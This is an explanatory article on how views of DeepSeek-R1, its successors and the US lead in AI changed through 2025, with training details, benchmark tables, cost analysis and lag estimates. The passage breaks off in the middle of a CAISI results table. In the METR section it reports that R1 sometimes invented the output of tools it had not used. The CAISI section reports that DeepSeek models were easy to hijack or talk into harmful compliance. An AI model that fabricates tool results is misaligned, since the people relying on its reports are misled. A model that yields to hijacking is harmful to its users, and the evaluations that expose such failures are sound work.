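# How opinion on DeepSeek-R1 and the US lead in AI shifted through 2025

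## What did DeepSeek-R1 show in January 2025, and why did it cause alarm?

DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, China, released the large language model DeepSeek-R1 on 20 January 2025. R1 is a reasoning model, trained to work through a problem at length before answering. It is also an open-weight model, so anyone can download its trained parameters and run them. On several mathematics and programming tests, R1 performed about as well as o1, a reasoning model from OpenAI, the San Francisco company behind ChatGPT. At the time, o1 was a frontier model, one of the most capable AI models publicly available.

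Within days, US technology shares fell sharply, and some commentators wrote that the American lead in AI was gone. Such a lead is naturally measured by the lag, the number of months between the release of a frontier model and that of a follower's model that matches it on a stated criterion. The US government had tried to keep the lag long with export controls that restrict the sale of advanced AI chips to China.

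### What OpenAI's o1 had already shown

OpenAI had started this line of work in September 2024, when *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced o1. The model writes out a long series of intermediate steps, called a "chain of thought", before it answers. OpenAI trained it with reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model makes many attempts at a problem, a scoring rule grades them, and training makes the better ones more likely. On the 2024 AIME, a competition exam for strong US high-school students, OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems, while o1 solved 74% with one attempt at each. Accuracy also rose steadily with the computing power OpenAI used for RL and, separately, with the time the model spent on each question, which gave developers ways to improve models besides making them bigger.

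OpenAI at first released only a weaker preview to the public, which scored about 45% on the same exam. The finished model reached ChatGPT in December, and OpenAI (2024) reported 79.2% for an updated version dated 17 December. OpenAI kept the raw chains of thought hidden, citing competitive advantage as one reason.

That did not hold others back for long. When OpenAI previewed o1's successor, o3, on 20 December, the software developer Simon Willison could already list similar models in his live blog of the event. They came from Google, the Chinese developer Qwen and DeepSeek, which had released an early version of R1. OpenAI reported a score of 96.7% for o3 on AIME. The same slide gave o1 83.3%, which was OpenAI's figure for a majority vote over 64 attempts, so o3's score is not directly comparable with single-attempt scores. Only safety testers could use o3 at that point. When R1 came out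 a month later, it therefore matched the best reasoning model OpenAI was selling, but OpenAI had already shown a better one.

### How DeepSeek trained R1

DeepSeek started from DeepSeek-V3, a general model it had released in December 2024. As a "mixture of experts", V3 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token (a word or piece of a word), which reduces the computation needed. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes two models built on V3.

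R1-Zero is the cleaner experiment because DeepSeek skipped the usual stage of training on worked examples and applied RL directly to the V3 base model, using questions whose answers a program could check. For mathematics, the program compared the final answer with the known one, and for code, it ran the tests. The model also earned a reward for putting its reasoning in a separate, marked-off part of the response, but neither reward depended on the content of that reasoning.

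For each question the model produced 16 answers, and each answer $i$ got a reward $r_i$. The algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization, then scored each answer against its own group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

If 4 of the 16 answers are right (reward 1) and 12 are wrong (reward 0), ignoring the reward for format, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer gets +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Training makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely, and it limits how far one update can change the model. If all 16 are right, or all wrong, they get the same reward and the model learns nothing from the question, so the useful questions are the ones it gets right only some of the time. The older standard method needs a second model, usually about as large as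 the first, to estimate how well an answer is going. Here the group average replaces that estimate and takes almost no extra computation.

Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew longer, and words such as "wait" and "mistake" became five to seven times as common. But the output was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one chain of thought. So for R1, the team first fine-tuned V3 on a few thousand readable examples and ran RL again. They used the resulting model to generate about 600,000 correct reasoning samples, added about 200,000 samples of writing, factual questions and other tasks, and fine-tuned on all of these samples. They then ran a second round of RL, partly to make the model more helpful and harmless.

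The main scores from DeepSeek's paper, with V3 included to show what the reasoning training added:

| Test | What it measures | V3 | R1 | o1 (17 Dec 2024) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | competition mathematics, % | 39.2 | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| MATH-500 | mathematics problems, % | 90.2 | 97.3 | 96.4 |
| Codeforces | programming contests, rating | 1134 | 2029 | 2061 |
| GPQA Diamond | graduate-level science, % | 59.1 | 71.5 | 75.7 |
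| SWE-bench Verified | fixing real software bugs, % | 42.0 | 49.2 | 48.9 |
| Aider-Polyglot | code editing in several languages, % | 49.6 | 53.3 | 61.7 |
| SimpleQA | recall of obscure facts, % | 24.9 | 30.1 | 47.0 |

R1 was about level with o1 in contest mathematics and contest programming. Its lead on AIME was well under one exam question. It trailed o1 slightly on science and by a lot on code editing and factual recall. R1 doubled V3's AIME score but improved much less on software engineering, which Guo and colleagues attributed to slow tests that made large-scale RL impractical for those tasks.

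The comparison is limited because DeepSeek did not test R1 and o1 under identical conditions. It had trouble accessing o1 from mainland China, so it copied o1's scores from OpenAI's reports. Its SimpleQA score for o1 differs from the 42.6 in OpenAI's December announcement, though R1 scores lower than o1 on either figure. Some outside evidence came from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two anonymous answers. On 24 January, R1 tied for first place there with o1 and an experimental Google model in the ranking adjusted for style. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates AI models for the US government at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, did not publish tests of DeepSeek's models until later in the year.

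### The week of 27 January

The public encountered R1 through a free chat app, which by Monday 27 January had overtaken ChatGPT in downloads from Apple's App Store, according to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *DeepSeek sparks AI stock selloff; Nvidia posts record market-cap loss*. That day Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, fell just under 17% and lost $593 billion in value, more than double the previous record one-day loss for any company on Wall Street. The Nasdaq index fell 3.1%, and an index of semiconductor firms fell 9.2%, its worst day since March 2020.

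Chipmakers' shares fell the most. Broadcom lost 17.4% and Marvell 19.1%, while Microsoft, OpenAI's backer, lost only 2.1%. This pattern suggests that investors were more worried about demand for hardware than about American models having lost. Brian Jacobsen, an economist at Annex Wealth Management, said that day that if DeepSeek really had a cheaper method, it could mean fewer chips, power plants and data centres. AI shares had rallied only the previous Wednesday on Stargate, a plan for $500 billion of AI infrastructure.

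Marc Andreessen, the venture capitalist and co-founder of Netscape, supplied the phrase that stuck. On Sunday 26 January he posted that R1 was "AI's Sputnik moment", a reference to the Soviet satellite that beat the United States into space in 1957. Hetzner (2025) went further in *Marc Andreessen warns Chinese ChatGPT rival DeepSeek is ‘AI’s Sputnik moment’*, writing that China might be about to overtake the US.

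The bluntest claim was that the US had lost its lead. In *Has China pulled ahead in the race for AI supremacy?*, Gary Marcus wrote that the race was over, at least for now, "and the US didn't win". He argued only that the US was no longer decisively ahead, which is compatible with a tie. According to Slashdot's *Scale AI CEO Says China Has Quickly Caught the US With DeepSeek*, Alexandr Wang, then head of the training-data company Scale AI, had told the World Economic Forum in Davos on 23 January that the US might have led for a decade but that DeepSeek's V3, an "earth-shattering model", had changed things.

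Others focused more on what had protected the US lead. Investors had assumed that only a handful of firms had the money and chips to compete, and Hetzner argued that R1 put this in doubt. In *DeepSeek has created a 21st-century Sputnik moment*, the columnist Fareed Zakaria said the American belief that funding, chips and innovation would keep the country well ahead now looked "like hubris".

Export controls were criticized on the same grounds. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) made the fullest case that the controls may have sped China up, because engineers who cannot buy unlimited computing power have to use what they have efficiently. A remark by DeepSeek's own chief executive, quoted in *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), complicates this view. He said that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced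 chips are the problem".

### What the $5.6 million paid for

Much of this depended on DeepSeek's estimate that V3 cost $5.576 million to train. Marcus wrote that V3 had needed roughly one-fiftieth of the training cost of earlier models, and Brookings made its case conditional on DeepSeek's cost claims proving accurate. DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) bases the estimate on 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H800s, at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. Pre-training took 2.664 million of those hours, extending the length of text the model can handle took 119,000, and later training took 5,000.

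This is the cost of V3's final training run alone. It excludes research, failed experiments, salaries, chip purchases and any spending on R1.

DeepSeek's reported cost is credible as the price of one training run. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used general formulas to estimate that training V3 took about 2.5 million chip-hours, close to the 2.8 million that DeepSeek reported. The saving was also real. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* compares V3 with Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta that performed about as well or worse and took 30.84 million hours on the better H100 chip. That is eleven times as many hours as V3 took, though far less than fifty times.

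DeepSeek did not publish R1's own training cost until September 2025, when a revised version of the paper appeared in *Nature*. Guo and colleagues report 101,000 chip-hours for R1-Zero, 5,000 for creating training data and 41,000 for R1, a total of 147,000 hours, or $294,000 at the same $2 rate. Headlines such as CTV News' *China’s DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train* are easy to misread, because that sum covers only the reasoning stage. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* points out that it comes on top of the roughly $6 million spent on the base model. Using the unrounded base-model figure, the total is about $5.9 million, and R1's share is around 5%.

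### Early dissent

Dario Amodei published the most detailed reply, *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, on 29 January. He runs Anthropic, which competes with DeepSeek and had no reasoning model of its own to sell at that point, and he had been campaigning for tighter export controls for weeks. He had reasons to want R1 to look ordinary and the controls to look necessary, but he also had cost figures that outsiders lacked.

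Amodei wrote that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, so the popular comparison between DeepSeek's $6 million and American billions set the cost of a single training run against the spending of whole companies. DeepSeek reportedly owned about 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper-generation chips, worth around $1 billion. Amodei could not confirm this, but if it is right, DeepSeek's total spending was not far from that of US labs.

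He then argued that V3 was in line with the existing trend in costs. He estimated that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls about fourfold a year, so a model as good as last year's American ones should cost about a quarter as much. He also judged V3 to be somewhat worse than those models, by a factor of about two in cost terms, so the trend would predict a cost of about an eighth of theirs. Eight times V3's $5.6 million is about $45 million, and if Sonnet cost less than that, V3 did not beat the trend.

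The argument depends heavily on the fourfold rate, which Amodei offers as a guess. His own team's 2020 estimate was 1.68-fold a year, for algorithms alone. At that rate, the break-even drops to about $19 million, and V3 looks like a genuine jump. He is probably right that progress had sped up since 2020, but the inputs don't justify the confidence of "on-trend at best". His guess about R1 has held up better. He wrote that producing it from V3 was "probably very cheap" because RL on reasoning was so new that small sums bought large gains, and that several companies could therefore do it until spending on this stage grew. The $294,000 figure supports his claim about the cost.

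Amodei judged that V3 came "close to the performance of US models 7-10 months older", based on when the two companies trained their models rather than when they released them. The next day, *Anthropic CEO* (2025), an article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, argued that the Claude 3.5 Sonnet he praised as better at coding was the later version, while the age gap applied to the original. The objection is fair, because Amodei's essay never separates the two. In DeepSeek's own table, V3 scored below the later version, from October 2024, on fixing software bugs (42.0% to 50.8%) but well above it on AIME (39.2% to 16.0%). A commenter on the LessWrong post *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls* objected that Amodei called R1 less interesting than V3 and never mentioned R1-Zero, arguably the most important result.

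Amodei defended export controls by arguing that they were never meant to stop a company from getting a few tens of thousands of chips. DeepSeek had bought many of its chips legally, either before the rules tightened or through gaps that remained. He thought the controls would matter when the best models needed millions of chips.

Most policy researchers outside the AI companies took positions between Andreessen's and Amodei's. In *DeepSeek's Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race*, Yasir Atalan of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, rejected the Sputnik comparison because Sputnik owed little to American technology, while DeepSeek still ran on American chips. But he thought the US lead was smaller than people had assumed, and he wanted more targeted controls with better enforcement. He also expected cheaper training to raise demand for chips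 in the long run, whereas the market had priced in a fall in demand on Monday.

*DeepSeek* (Froman, 2025) collected the views of several fellows at the Council on Foreign Relations. Rush Doshi thought it was premature to weaken the export controls while so much about DeepSeek's chips remained unknown. Michael Horowitz thought US companies were still ahead, but that being first might not be worth much because DeepSeek could build on existing models, including the outputs of closed ones like OpenAI's. Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation. DeepSeek later told *Nature*'s referees that R1 had not learned by copying OpenAI's reasoning examples, but conceded that V3's web data contained text from OpenAI's models.

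Horowitz's point holds even if that denial is true. On this view, DeepSeek is a fast follower, a developer that reproduces a capability soon after another developer has shown it is possible. R1 is then an example of diffusion, the spread of a capability from the developer that first had it to others. A fast follower can reduce the leader's profits without ever taking the lead.

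## Why did DeepSeek's later releases in 2025 cause so little alarm?

In January, Dario Amodei had predicted that several companies could build a model like R1 cheaply, but only until developers began spending heavily on RL. OpenAI was already doing so. On 16 April 2025 it released o3, which it had previewed in December, to paying ChatGPT users. OpenAI (2025) reported that it had increased the computing power it used for RL tenfold and that performance was still improving. It had also used RL to teach o3 when to search the web, run code or manipulate an image while reasoning. Outside experts found that o3 made 20% fewer major errors than o1 on difficult real-world tasks.

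DeepSeek still shaped how journalists reported OpenAI's new reasoning models. In *OpenAI debuts new 'reasoning' models and coding agent*, Kahn (2025) described OpenAI as trying to retake the lead in reasoning models after R1 had upset assumptions about the American edge. But he also listed American rivals. In February Anthropic had released a model that could either answer at once or reason first, and in March Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which beat OpenAI's smaller o3-mini on numerous tests. By then R1 was three months old and no longer the obvious alternative to OpenAI.

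### Two readings of R1-0528

On 28 May, DeepSeek released R1-0528, an update to R1 with the same architecture. DeepSeek improved the model by using more computing power in the training that follows the base model, and it now reasons for longer. According to DeepSeek's figures in The Decoder's *Deepseek's R1 model closes the gap with OpenAI and Google*, the average response on the AIME 2025 exam grew from 12,000 to 23,000 tokens, and accuracy rose from 70% to 87.5%.

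*DeepSeek's R1 leaps over xAI, Meta and Anthropic* (2025), by the testing company Artificial Analysis, gave the most favourable assessment of the update. The company runs seven evaluations itself and combines them into an Intelligence Index. R1-0528 scored 68, up from 60 for the January version and level with Gemini 2.5 Pro. OpenAI had made the same gain between o1 (62) and o3 (70). Artificial Analysis concluded that DeepSeek was tied as the world's second AI lab, that China was "neck and neck" with the US, and that DeepSeek had so far kept up with OpenAI's tenfold increase in reinforcement learning. The scores don't show that DeepSeek matched this increase, because a follower may need less computing power than the leader to make the same gain.

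Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, ran its own tests and got less flattering results. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *DeepSeek-r1-0528 Did Not Have a Moment*, quotes them alongside estimates by the forecaster Peter Wildeford of how many months R1-0528 was behind the best US models. Epoch AI's *DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025)* lists some of the same scores. In the table, all scores are percentages:

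| Test | R1, January | R1-0528 | Leading US model | DeepSeek's own figure for R1-0528 | Wildeford's lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 72 | 76 | 84 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 81 | about 5 months |
| MATH Level 5 (mathematics) | 93 | 97 | 98 (o3) | – | about 4 months |
| OTIS Mock AIME (harder mathematics) | 53 | 66 | 84 (o3) | – | – |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | – | 33 | – | 57.6 | about 11 months |

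Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. Artificial Analysis found the biggest gains in competition mathematics (21 points), code generation (15) and science questions (10). A program can quickly check answers to problems like these, which makes them suitable for RL. DeepSeek had found RL much harder to apply to software engineering, and Wildeford's estimate is longest in that area.

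The 11-month estimate also depends on how Epoch AI ran SWE-bench, a test in which a model works through a scaffold, a program that lets it open files and run commands. Using a standard scaffold, Epoch AI found that R1-0528 often submitted a fix without checking it thoroughly. A developer who posts as xjdr, and whose own set-up makes the model write and pass tests, complained that it was "overly thorough". If the 57.6% that DeepSeek reported is the fairer figure, R1-0528 was ahead of both o1 (48.9%) and the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet (50.8%), and the lag falls to seven months or less. But 57.6% is probably generous, because developers choose scaffolds that suit their models.

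The four-month estimate for mathematics is also shaky, because the best models already scored close to the maximum on MATH Level 5. Wildeford wrote that this should be the last time anyone used it for such a comparison. On the harder mock exam, R1-0528 scored 18 points below o3.

Even the independent testers disagree about R1-0528's results on science questions. Mowshowitz trusted Epoch AI's score of 76% over DeepSeek's 81% because DeepSeek decides which results to publish. But Artificial Analysis measured a 10-point improvement, close to DeepSeek's figure of 9.5, while Epoch AI found only 4, with overlapping margins of error. R1-0528 seems to have been close to the frontier on short problems with checkable answers and well behind it on longer software work.

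### The missing panic

Many early headlines were favourable. VentureBeat put R1-0528 "near parity" with o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in reasoning. *China's DeepSeek closes in on US rival OpenAI* (Jiang, 2025) relied on benchmark results from DeepSeek. Adina Yakefu, a researcher at Hugging Face, told CNBC that DeepSeek was "not just catching up, it's competing". Mowshowitz pointed out that Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models, has an interest in that conclusion. Some experienced users still agreed with it. One of them, xjdr, found R1-0528 mostly interchangeable with the latest models from Google and Anthropic. Teortaxes, a pseudonymous commentator who follows DeepSeek closely, thought the January R1 had been a rushed preview and that R1-0528 was the product DeepSeek would have released with more time and staff.

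But the release caused little alarm. Mowshowitz searched the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal* and found no coverage of it. Nvidia's shares, which had fallen sharply in January, rose about 4%. DeepSeek had called the release a "minor trial upgrade". GDN Online noted that it came with few details at first, while R1 had come with a full research paper.

Mowshowitz took the quiet response in May as evidence that the model was not at the frontier. If an open-weight model at that price had been, he argued, enthusiasts would have noticed and been shouting about it. His argument is weakened by his own belief that the uproar in January was out of proportion to R1's quality, which suggests that public reaction is a poor guide to how good a model is. He half concedes this when he wonders whether people were underreacting.

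His explanation of January is more convincing. He thinks R1 was an impressive model but not a very surprising one, and that circumstances turned it into a shock:

- **Cost.** People made the mistake that Amodei had pointed out, and compared the price of one training run with the entire budgets of American labs.
- **The app.** It was free and well designed, and it showed the model's chain of thought, which OpenAI kept hidden. As a fast follower, DeepSeek had little to lose by showing it. Users enjoyed watching the model reason and thought it better than it was.
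- **Timing.** R1 came out just before a series of American releases, when DeepSeek looked its best relative to its competitors. Mowshowitz thinks it was clear within two weeks that American labs were still ahead.
- **Cheap RL.** Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei that RL was still cheap enough for a company with few chips to compete, and he expected DeepSeek's shortage of computing power to hurt it more as training runs grew.

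He adds that both admirers of China and China hawks wanted a story in which China had caught up, and that people assumed a company closing the gap would soon take the lead.

The Intelligence Index offers some support for this. R1 was two points behind o1, and R1-0528 was two points behind o3. If the gap to OpenAI's best model was about the same, its size can't explain why only R1 caused alarm, but novelty could. Petr Baudis, another commentator Mowshowitz quotes, recalled that people were hungry for R1 because there were no other interesting reasoning models outside OpenAI. By May there were several such models.

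The argument about cheap RL had less support at this point. R1-0528 had gained as many points as o3, which seems unlikely for a company short of computing power. R2, R1's full successor, was going to be the better test.

### What would R2 have shown?

Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, didn't expect R2 to reveal much about DeepSeek's long-term position. He assumed DeepSeek would build it on a base model similar to V3. He thought all the leading developers were still running what amounted to small trials of RL, and that serious scaling would come later in 2025 and in 2026. A good R2 would therefore show that DeepSeek could do well at that small scale, which R1 had already shown.

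Mowshowitz expected to learn a lot from R2 about how far behind DeepSeek was and how much its shortage of chips mattered. He thought it would be "a huge deal" if R2 held its position better than R1 had. A disappointing R2 would be strong evidence that people had overreacted in January, and a long delay would also be informative. Teortaxes agreed because DeepSeek seemed to be rebuilding its data, RL methods and architecture all at once.

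The disagreement was largely about what R2 would be. If it was R1's recipe with more reinforcement learning, Brundage was right that it would be little evidence about the next stage. If DeepSeek was also changing the base model, R2 would test whether the company had the resources for that stage.

### The R2 delay

R2, the planned successor to R1, didn't arrive. The expected date came from a February Reuters story, carried by The Japan Times (2025), in which unnamed people familiar with DeepSeek said the company had planned to release R2 in early May but now wanted it out sooner. DeepSeek hoped the model would be better at coding and able to reason in languages other than English.

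In late June, the technology publication The Information reported that DeepSeek had set no release date for R2 because its chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, was dissatisfied with the model's performance. Reuters' *DeepSeek R2 launch stalled as CEO balks at progress, The Information reports* (2025) says the story relied on two unnamed people. The Decoder's *Deepseek's R2 is reportedly delayed as US export controls create a shortage* adds that Nvidia chips had become scarce in China, especially the H20, whose export the US had recently banned.

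The Financial Times gave a fuller explanation on 14 August, which Mowshowitz quotes at length in *DeepSeek v3.1 Is Not Having a Moment*. Eleanor Olcott and Zijing Wu reported that after R1 came out, Chinese authorities encouraged DeepSeek to use Huawei's Ascend chips instead of Nvidia's, but training R2 on them ran into persistent technical problems. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept Huawei's for inference (running the trained model). Huawei sent engineers to DeepSeek's office, but according to TrendForce's *DeepSeek R2 Model Launch Reportedly Delayed Amid Huawei Ascend Chip Hurdles* (2025), there had still been no successful training run on Ascend.

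All of this rests on unnamed sources. Three people told the Financial Times about the switch to Huawei and back, but only one is cited for the claim that the chip problems were the main reason R2 missed May. SiliconANGLE's *DeepSeek R2 model release reportedly held back by faulty Huawei chips* (2025) dates the authorities' request to after the H20 ban in April, which would be too late to explain a missed launch in early May. The Financial Times places the request after R1's release in January, which fits better.

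TrendForce cites the Chinese outlet Mydrivers, whose industry sources instead blamed poor training data and a severe shortage of advanced chips. The various accounts are compatible, since a company short of Nvidia chips has more reason to try Huawei's, and a failed training run could leave its chief executive unhappy with the result. In every account except the complaint about data, DeepSeek's problem was access to good chips, as Liang had said it would be.

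That supports Mowshowitz's expectation about computing power, but it makes the delay weak evidence about the skill of DeepSeek's engineers. Mowshowitz accepted that it was unfair to put all the blame on DeepSeek if the authorities had pushed it to use worse hardware. Ritwik Gupta, an AI researcher at Berkeley, told the Financial Times that Huawei was having "growing pains" and that leading models would eventually be trained on its chips.

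### GPT-5 and V3.1

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August and reported scores of 94.6% on AIME 2025 and 74.9% on SWE-bench Verified. Epoch AI's *GPT-5* reports 86% on GPQA Diamond, 91% on the mock AIME and 74% on SWE-bench Verified. Ten weeks earlier, R1-0528 had scored 76%, 66% and 33% on the same tests.

Even so, GPT-5 disappointed many people. Understanding AI contrasts Nathan Lambert, a researcher who called the release "phenomenal", with Gary Marcus, who called it "overdue, overhyped and underwhelming". Mowshowitz, in *GPT-5*, described a "Reverse DeepSeek Moment", in which the forces that had inflated R1's reputation now worked against OpenAI after a botched launch. He worried that officials in Washington would wrongly conclude that AI progress had stalled. The next day, the Chinese business publication Caixin published a commentary titled *How China Could Keep Up With the Global AI Race*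 (2025), which suggests that at least some Chinese observers did not think their country was ahead.

DeepSeek announced V3.1 two weeks later, on 21 August. It had trained the V3 base model on another 840 billion tokens and combined quick answers and step-by-step reasoning in one model. DeepSeek called it "our first step toward the agent era", meaning models that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks. It did not present V3.1 as a leap in reasoning. Willison, in *DeepSeek 3.1*, quotes its claim of "comparable answer quality" to R1-0528 with faster responses, and cites an observation that V3.1 got the same scores on three tests with 25–50% fewer tokens.

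Two *Fortune* headlines were much bolder: Goldman (2025), *China’s DeepSeek quietly releases an open-source rival to GPT-5*, and the next morning's newsletter, Nusca (2025), *Taking stock of DeepSeek V3.1, a new rival to OpenAI’s GPT-5*. Goldman wrote that experts said V3.1 matched GPT-5 on some benchmarks, but she named neither the experts nor the benchmarks. The two people she quoted on the model praised its hybrid design and DeepSeek's steady improvement, and Goldman herself called V3.1 "less of a leap" than R1. On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5 scored 74.9% and V3.1 scored 66%, according to their developers.

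Few people seemed interested in settling the question. Mowshowitz tried to poll his followers on V3.1, but well over 90% of respondents only wanted to see the results. Artificial Analysis gave V3.1 a score of 60 and R1 a score of 59 on an index that it had evidently recalculated since May. Mowshowitz judged V3.1 a small upgrade, and he didn't think much less of DeepSeek for it because he thought companies should release small upgrades. He was still waiting for R2 or V4.

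Shares in Chinese chipmakers did rise after the release, as a reader noted in a comment on Mowshowitz's post. DeepSeek had trained V3.1 with a number format designed for Chinese chips that were about to be released. The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly delayed its latest AI model after technical issues* described this as a sign that more powerful domestic hardware was on the way. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was also less relaxed than the muted reception suggests. He told reporters that month that competition from Chinese open models had influenced OpenAI's decision to release open-weight models. He said the world would otherwise be "mostly built on Chinese open-source models", Goldman reports.

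## How many months behind was DeepSeek, and how is that measured?

Peter Wildeford estimated that R1-0528 was four to 11 months behind, depending on the test. Epoch AI tried to avoid this variation by combining many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It found that every frontier model on the index since 2023 had come from the US and that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14.

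### From test scores to months

A plain average of test scores would mislead, because some tests are much harder than others and few models have taken all of them. The ECI treats benchmarks more like exam questions. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, explains that each model $m$ has a capability $C_m$, while each benchmark $b$ has a difficulty $D_b$ (the capability a model needs to score 50%) and a slope $a_b$ (how sharply scores rise with capability). The expected score is then

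$$s_{m,b} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a_b(C_m-D_b)}}$$

A single statistical fit finds the values that best reproduce all the known scores. On the resulting scale, the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150.

Epoch AI measures the lag by taking the best Chinese model available on each day and finding how long it had been since the leading US model was no better, counting scores within one point as equal. It then averages these lags over all the days. The lag peaked at 14 months in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023.

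The table below applies the same rule to DeepSeek alone. It includes V3.2-Exp, an experimental model from September 2025, and V3.2, the finished version from December. The scores and error ranges are Epoch AI's. The lags and gaps are calculated from those scores and were not published by Epoch AI. Each lag is counted from the release of the US model that DeepSeek had matched or passed.

| DeepSeek model | ECI (error range) | US frontier model matched or passed | Lag at release | Best US model that day | Gap in points |
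|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, 20 January | 139.3 (136.9–141.2) | o1-preview, 135.3, September 2024 | 4 months | o1, 142.3 | 3 |
| R1-0528, 28 May | 141.8 (139.0–143.8) | o1, 142.3, December 2024 | nearly 6 months | o3, 146.8 | 5 |
| V3.2-Exp, 29 September | 144.7 (141.4–148.6) | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 144.0, March 2025 | 6 months | GPT-5, 150.0 | 5 |
| V3.2, 1 December | 144.6 (141.0–147.2) | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 144.0, March 2025 | 8 months | Gemini 3 Pro, 154.0 | 9 |

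Counting from o1-preview puts R1 four months behind, which slightly overstates the lag because R1 was well above that model. Counting from December 2024, when o1 lifted the US frontier above R1's level, gives a lag of only about six weeks. Epoch AI's four-month minimum fits only the first method. Both methods are reasonable, because capabilities jump with each release and a follower usually lands somewhere between two US models.

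A developer's lag is shortest on release day, because it grows every day until the developer releases a better model. V3.1 scored 138.5 on this index, slightly below the original R1, so just before V3.2-Exp came out, DeepSeek's best model was still R1-0528, which matched a US model that was nearly ten months old.

The error ranges are wide compared with the differences between models. R1's range overlaps with those of both o1-preview and o1, and V3.2's runs from below o1 to level with o3. Scores also change as Epoch AI adds test results. In its 2026 data, V3.2's score rises from 144.6 to 146.5. That puts it just within a point of Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI that had narrowly outscored o3 in July 2025. The same rule then gives V3.2 a lag of under five months instead of eight. A single model's lag deserves little weight when a revision of less than two points can shorten it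 by three months.

DeepSeek's lag is also a poor guide to China's lag. In July 2025 the Chinese company Alibaba released a version of its Qwen3 model that scored 145.3, matching Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had come out four months earlier, in March. DeepSeek matched Gemini 2.5 Pro two months after Alibaba did. When that version of Qwen3 came out, DeepSeek's lag was nearly eight months, so anyone who watched only DeepSeek that summer would have thought the US lead was about twice as long as it was.

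### METR's agent tests

METR, a research group that tests how much AI models can do on their own, used a measure closer to ordinary work. METR gives a model a computer and a set of tasks, many in programming, cybersecurity and AI research, and times human experts on the same tasks. It then estimates the model's "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long human experts take, at which the model succeeds half the time.

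METR's *DeepSeek-R1 Evaluation Results*, from March 2025, gave R1 a time horizon of about 35 minutes. This was slightly better than o1-preview, placing R1 near the September 2024 frontier, but much worse than the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. METR said the best open-weight models matched the state of the art from seven months earlier, apparently counting back from the report's date. Counting from o1-preview's release to R1's gives a gap of four months, the same as on the ECI.

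More surprisingly, the reasoning training had helped little. It had doubled V3's score on AIME, but V3's horizon was already about 33 minutes. On six AI research problems, R1 did only about as well as V3 and GPT-4o. METR noticed that R1 sometimes made up the output of tools it hadn't used and was bad at recovering from its mistakes. METR suspected basic training for agent work would help a lot. It had also spent less than a week adapting its software to R1, so R1 may have been capable of more.

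In June METR published results for R1-0528 alongside new estimates for the earlier models:

| Model | Release | Time horizon in minutes (error range) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, new version | October 2024 | 29 (13–58) |
| o1 | December 2024 | 39 (18–82) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 27 (14–51) |
| o3 | April 2025 | 92 (46–169) |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | May 2025 | 31 (13–64) |

METR concluded that DeepSeek's mid-2025 models were similar to the frontier models of late 2024. If the closest match is Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek was about seven months behind, the low end of Dario Amodei's January estimate for V3. METR's ranges are wide, and it spent only about one working day adapting its set-up to each model. Still, the R1-0528 update, which had impressed Artificial Analysis, added only four minutes to R1's time horizon. At an 80% success rate, R1-0528's horizon was under four minutes,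 slightly shorter than R1's, while o3's was 20 minutes.

### CAISI's first study

The US government published its own comparison on 30 September 2025. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compared R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 with GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks, some public and some that CAISI had built with universities and federal agencies. The best US model beat V3.1, the best DeepSeek model, on almost every test. The gap was largest in software engineering and cybersecurity, where the best US model solved "over 20% more tasks". CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models were much easier to hijack or to talk into complying with harmful requests, and more likely to repeat the Chinese government's narratives.

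Howard Lutnick, the Secretary of Commerce, whose department includes NIST, summarized the results as showing that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". Whether that is fair depends on the subject. In December CAISI published many of the scores again when it tested Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. All figures are percentages:

| Test | GPT-5 | Opus 4 | gpt-oss | V3.1 | Kimi K2 Thinking |
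|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench (cybersecurity) | 65.6 | 66.7 | 42.2 | 36.7 | 50.5 |
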